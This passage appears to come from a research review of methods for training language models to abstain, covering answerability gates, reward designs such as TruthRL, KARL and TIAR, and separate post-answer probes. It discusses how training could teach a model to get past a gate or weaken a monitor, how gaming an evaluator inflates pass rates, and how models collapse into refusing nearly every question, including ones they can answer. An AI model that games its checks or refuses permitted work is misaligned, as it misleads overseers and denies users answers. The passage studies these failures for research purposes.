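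Training can teach a model to get past a gate only if the model can influence the gate's decision. It has no influence if the gate is a separate model that reads only the user's original request. It may have some if the gate uses its hidden states or reads text it wrote earlier in an agentic task. Optimising a model against a monitor can weaken the monitor. The pressure may still be slight for single questions, because reinforcement learning usually rewards or penalises what a model has written, and a model that the gate stops at the start has written nothing.

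### Adapting to a fixed gate or a changing one

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) distinguishes adaptation to a fixed evaluator from mutual adaptation, where developers revise the evaluator in response. A gate that stays frozen throughout training is a fixed evaluator. But probes lose accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning, so a developer may refit the gate after each round, which leads to mutual adaptation.

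A higher pass rate under such pressure doesn't show that the model has improved. Wahi cites a system in which a revised prompt raised the pass rate given by an automated judge from 23.1% to 80.0% but didn't make the system more precise at identifying defects. The paper also shows that keeping a model close to its starting behaviour isn't a sufficient safeguard, because the evaluator's flaw may lie close to that behaviour. It presents a theoretical framework, with no new experiments on language models.

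Theory can also indicate when an agent gains more from real improvement than from only appearing to improve. In *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026), an agent takes a series of increasingly hard tests with increasing rewards. At each level it can raise its true ability or, with less effort, raise only the feature that the test observes. If the test estimates a probability η that the agent qualifies, it withholds a verdict with probability 4η(1 − η). At η = 0.5, the test never reaches a verdict. At η = 0.9, it promotes the agent 57.6% of the time, demotes it 6.4% of the time and leaves it in place otherwise.

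An agent that looks only one step ahead always chooses whichever takes less effort, improving or gaming the test. However, part of any improvement carries over to the next test, while the gain from gaming disappears. Huang and colleagues show that if the tests get harder in suitably small steps, an agent that only improves can do better in the long run than one that only games. If the steps are badly chosen, gaming works better and unqualified agents reach high levels.

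For a gate, true improvement means a real increase in the model's chance of success. A gate on a single question resembles a single test, where gaming wins if it takes less effort than improving. Training over many rounds is more like the ladder, since abilities learned in one round help in the next. The comparison is loose, because the agents in the theory weigh known amounts of effort, whereas training only follows the score. None of these sources trains a language model against a separate answerability gate and checks whether the gate still works, which would test the incentive directly.

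### Rewarding the model for abstaining

Developers can instead give the model itself a reason to abstain. TruthRL, a common baseline, gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. An ideal learner would then answer whenever its chance of success exceeded 50%. But *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that a model trained with this reward in batches of 64 questions soon abstained on everything. It then stopped learning because all its responses earned the same reward.

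They trace the problem to how the training algorithm, GRPO, compares responses. GRPO samples a group of responses to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose a group contains six wrong answers and two abstentions. The average is −0.75, so each abstention gets a score of +1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58. Early in training, the most common mixed groups that affect abstention contain only errors and abstentions. The model therefore learns to abstain before it has had much chance to find right answers.

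### How the collapse happens

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, derive the collapse mathematically. Suppose the model answers with probability σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), where v is a number that training can change. The average reward for a question is σ(v) · m, where m = p − k(1 − p) is the value of an attempt. Training usually includes a KL penalty, which pulls the model back towards its starting behaviour v₀ with strength β. The combined push on v is

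σ(v) · (1 − σ(v)) · [m − β(v − v₀)].

If every question had its own v, each would settle at v₀ + m/β and the model would learn a sensible rule. In practice, questions share parameters, so losses on hard questions can also make the model abstain on easy ones. Suppose the model has a 0.9 chance of being right on half the questions and a 0.2 chance on the other half. With k = 4.5, an attempt is worth 0.45 on an easy question and −3.4 on a hard one, an average of −1.475. A change that affects all questions equally therefore pushes the model towards abstaining, even on the easy questions it should answer. With k = 1, the average is +0.1, so this push disappears.

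Once a model rarely answers, the KL penalty does little to move it back towards answering, because the factor σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) multiplies the gradients of both the reward and the penalty. This factor is 0.105 when the model answers 88% of questions and 0.000045 when it answers one in 22,000. The model can therefore keep abstaining on almost every question for a very long time. Meanwhile, its average reward rises from a negative value towards zero, which looks like progress on a training chart.

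GRPO also changes the penalty. Once answers are so rare that a group of G responses contains only one, that answer scores √(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, regardless of k. In a group of eight, an error scores −2.65 whether the designer set the penalty at 1 or at 9. The effective threshold therefore moves to 50%.

Che and colleagues confirmed the collapse in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using a training algorithm that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation and so can't cause this distortion. They tracked 500 questions that the model could answer. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 in all three runs. When forced to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control that removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter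 model also collapsed within ten steps, then recovered on most of the questions after more than 6,000 steps.

The researchers built the mix of questions so that answering everything would lose points. They also restricted the first word to an answer marker or a refusal marker, so the result may not carry over to refusals in free text. Stronger models are less exposed to this collapse. A model that gets 68% of questions right, as Fable did on the Artificial Analysis test, would lose points by answering everything only if the penalty exceeded about 2.1.

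### Repairs to the reward

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. Its reward is 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus a bonus for a right answer. The operator sets the confidence threshold for abstaining only after training.

The bonus for correct answers is essential because without it, a model that is right 40% of the time and reports 40% confidence earns 0.76 on average, while one that is always wrong and reports zero confidence earns 1. A bonus of 2 raises the first figure to 1.56 and leaves the second at 1. With that bonus, the smaller model's coverage rose from 47% to about 80% and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. In the single run with the larger model, coverage ended at 98% and accuracy at 94%.

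KARL keeps abstention in training but makes its reward depend on the question. If at least one sampled answer is right, a correct answer earns 1 and both errors and abstentions earn −1. If none is right, abstaining earns 1 and an error earns −1. In the first stage, half the training data uses a binary reward so that the model learns to answer before it learns to abstain. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, and its last two columns apply the scoring rule from the start of this section.

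| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −16.6 | −127.2 |
| Binary reward | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% | 12.6 | −74.8 |
| Ternary reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 23.4 | 0.4 |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.0 | −7.4 |

KARL reduced errors by 38.6 percentage points compared with the prompt alone, and also gave more correct answers. It has the highest score of the four when the penalty for an error is between about 0.5 and 1.5 points. For higher penalties, the plain ternary reward scores higher if training doesn't collapse.

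KARL's reward also restores some incentive to guess. If the model has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly and makes eight attempts, there is an 83% chance that at least one will be right. When that happens, the reward classes the question as answerable and penalizes an abstention as much as an error. This makes KARL a poor fit for an agent whose mistakes have serious consequences.

TIAR adjusts the ternary reward according to difficulty. If p̂ is the share of correct answers among a group's attempts, abstaining avoids an expected loss of 1 − p̂ and gives up an expected gain of p̂. TIAR adds the difference, 1 − 2p̂, to the abstention's score after GRPO has normalised the rewards. Adding it before normalisation would also change the scores of right and wrong answers, and doing so reduced accuracy by 0.76 points in one test.

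With Llama-3.1-8B, TIAR had a higher abstention F1 than the ternary reward on 17 of 31 datasets. This is weak evidence of an improvement, because a method with no advantage would do better on at least 17 datasets about a third of the time. Pan and colleagues also ran each version only once, for 20 steps. A weaker version of the adjustment did worse than both the full adjustment and no adjustment, which suggests that chance variation between runs matters.

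### Search agents that learn to refuse

Search agents are especially prone to collapsing into near-total refusal, because refusing is much easier to learn than searching successfully. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an error and 0.05 for refusing. To maximize its expected score, the agent should have answered whenever its chance of being correct exceeded 5%. Instead, the trained agent refused 99.9% of the questions and got none right. Without the reward for refusing, it had reached 49.3% accuracy.

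Agents that had first learned from 5,000 example searches did not collapse. With a reward of 0.2 for refusing, they refused 23.9% of questions and got 48.8% right. Adding unanswerable questions to the training data had unpredictable effects. When these questions made up 30% of the data, an agent trained from scratch refused 52.2% of the test questions, while one that had first learned from examples refused 1.8%.

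The proposed repair sets the reward for refusing at 1 − p^γ, where p is the success rate of an earlier version of the agent on that question. The designer chooses γ, the "courage" factor. If γ is 1, the agent does better by refusing than by answering when its chance of success is below 50%. If γ is 0.2, that threshold drops to about 25%. The system also lowers the reward when the agent refuses more often than expected and raises it when the agent refuses less often.

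For agents that had learned from examples, setting γ to 0.2 raised precision, the share of given answers that were right, from 55.9% to 66.2%, but lowered accuracy over all questions from 55.2% to 52.9%. Per 1,000 questions, the agents made about 157 fewer errors and gave 23 fewer correct answers. If a correct answer earns one point, this improves the total score when an error loses more than about 0.15 points. Zhang, Fan and colleagues tried several values of γ and found that 0.2 gave the best balance on the test questions, so the gain may be slightly smaller on new ones.

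### Keeping the decision outside training

The alternative is to train the model only to answer well and add a separate component afterwards. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with three methods that train a model to abstain, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. The separate component is a post-answer check, a probe that estimates whether the finished answer is right. For each comparison, the researchers set the probe's threshold so that both systems answered the same share of questions.

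The separate check's selective risk was on average 8.1 percentage points lower than that of R-Tuning, which teaches a model to say "I don't know" from examples, and 9.4 points lower than that of UCPO, a reinforcement learning method. Its average advantage over TruthRL was only 1.5 points, and it had the lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons. That advantage came from Qwen3-8B, where it was 5.05 points. On the other two models, the separate check did slightly worse than TruthRL on average.

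The study also examines why TruthRL beats a confidence threshold on the untrained model. The number of errors left after abstention is

errors before − net errors corrected − errors withheld.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 wrong. If it abstains on 30, 24 of which it would have got wrong, 16 errors remain among 70 answers. If training also corrects three more errors than it introduces, 13 remain. On average, 84.3% of TruthRL's abstentions fell on questions that the original model got wrong, compared with 84.6% for a threshold based on agreement between several sampled answers. TruthRL was therefore no better than the threshold at choosing when to abstain. Its remaining advantage came from better answers, which ordinary accuracy training can also provide.

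A separate component is also easier to adjust, because moving its threshold changes its coverage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, but its coverage varied by less than five percentage points in eight of nine settings.

Keeping a gate out of training also removes the model's incentive to get past it, because no reward depends on the gate's decision. However, accuracy training still encourages guessing. In this study, it gave −1 for both errors and abstentions, so the model had no reason to abstain when the check failed. Accuracy training also made some of the models' own confidence signals less reliable, especially in Llama. A probe refitted after training kept most of its accuracy, which is another reason to fit a gate only once the weights are final.

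A model trained to abstain needs no separate component and can respond to evidence that an agent finds partway through a task. It can also fail without warning, as the 3-billion-parameter model trained to decline did when its output format changed. For factual questions, control is a stronger reason to add a separate component than error reduction.

The evidence on gates that decide before the model answers is less direct, because the checks in this comparison had access to the answer. The closest result is the repair by Che and colleagues, which computed a confidence score by applying a linear layer to the prompt's hidden state. Setting a threshold on that score turns it into a pre-response gate. Training rewarded accurate confidence and never rewarded the model for getting past a gate.

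A developer can put a gate in front of a model trained to abstain, but the gate can only make the system more cautious. After TruthRL training, one model answered 20% of the questions in PopQA, one of the three question sets. Loosening a gate in front of that model could not raise its coverage to 40%.
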